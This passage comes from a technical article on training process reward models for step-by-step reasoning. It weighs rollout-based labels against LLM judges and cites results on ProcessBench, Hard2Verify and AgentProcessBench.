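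Consensus nodes avoid the noise of rollout labels but add a different kind. A solution that uses 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 never needs the intermediate price of 50, so averaging the node scores would penalize a valid shortcut. A solution can also state the right intermediate result for a wrong reason. Node scores only moderately predicted correctness on solutions from DeepSeek-V4-pro, which was not used to build the data. A correct solution would outscore an incorrect one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The experiments had no PRM baseline, so they show that intermediate rewards can help but not that nodes work better than cleaner step labels.

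### Are rollout labels still needed?

For short solutions to competition problems, a good reasoning model is a much better source of labels than rollouts. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, already averaged 87.9 on ProcessBench as a judge, while SCAN-Pro, one of the best PRMs trained on rollouts without a judge, scored 59.1. Rollouts may still help as a check on the judge's labels, but using them alone is hard to justify when a strong judge is available.

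A PRM is still useful at run time because it is fast. On four A100 GPUs, SCAN's PRMs evaluated 44 solutions per second. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size, judged one solution every two seconds and scored 53.4 on ProcessBench. A developer can use a slow judge once to label the training data, then use the PRM to score millions of solutions.

The case for judges is weaker on long solutions and outside mathematics. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which has several models look for defects in a solution's steps, excludes ProcessBench because that benchmark's solutions are much shorter than those in newer benchmarks. On one newer benchmark, Hard2Verify, the strongest PRMs score only 0.35 to 0.60. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps flagged and the share of right steps accepted, and it doesn't even require the PRM to find the exact first error.

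Judges may also make different mistakes in other fields. Qwen's judge mostly missed errors in mathematics, but *LSR-Ben* found that language models tend to flag too many errors in science and logic problems compared with PRMs. Such a judge would label correct steps as wrong, much as rollouts from a weak completer do. A filter tuned to catch a lenient judge's mistakes could then remove examples it should keep.

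*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests judges on the steps of AI agents that use tools. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering improved its accuracy at judging single steps by 6.1% and at locating the first error by 5.3%. Finding the first error was much harder on complex tasks. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's step accuracy was 2.9% lower on GAIA, a set of harder assistant tasks, than on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, while its first-error accuracy was 16.8% lower. Consensus filters that compare first-error locations would probably discard many more examples on such tasks.

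Rollouts could provide independent evidence where judges are less reliable, but only if a program can check the final result. For an agent, each rollout may also require running the tools again. The final test needs a different source from the one that supplied the labels. Yang and colleagues point out that using the same family of judges for both is circular.
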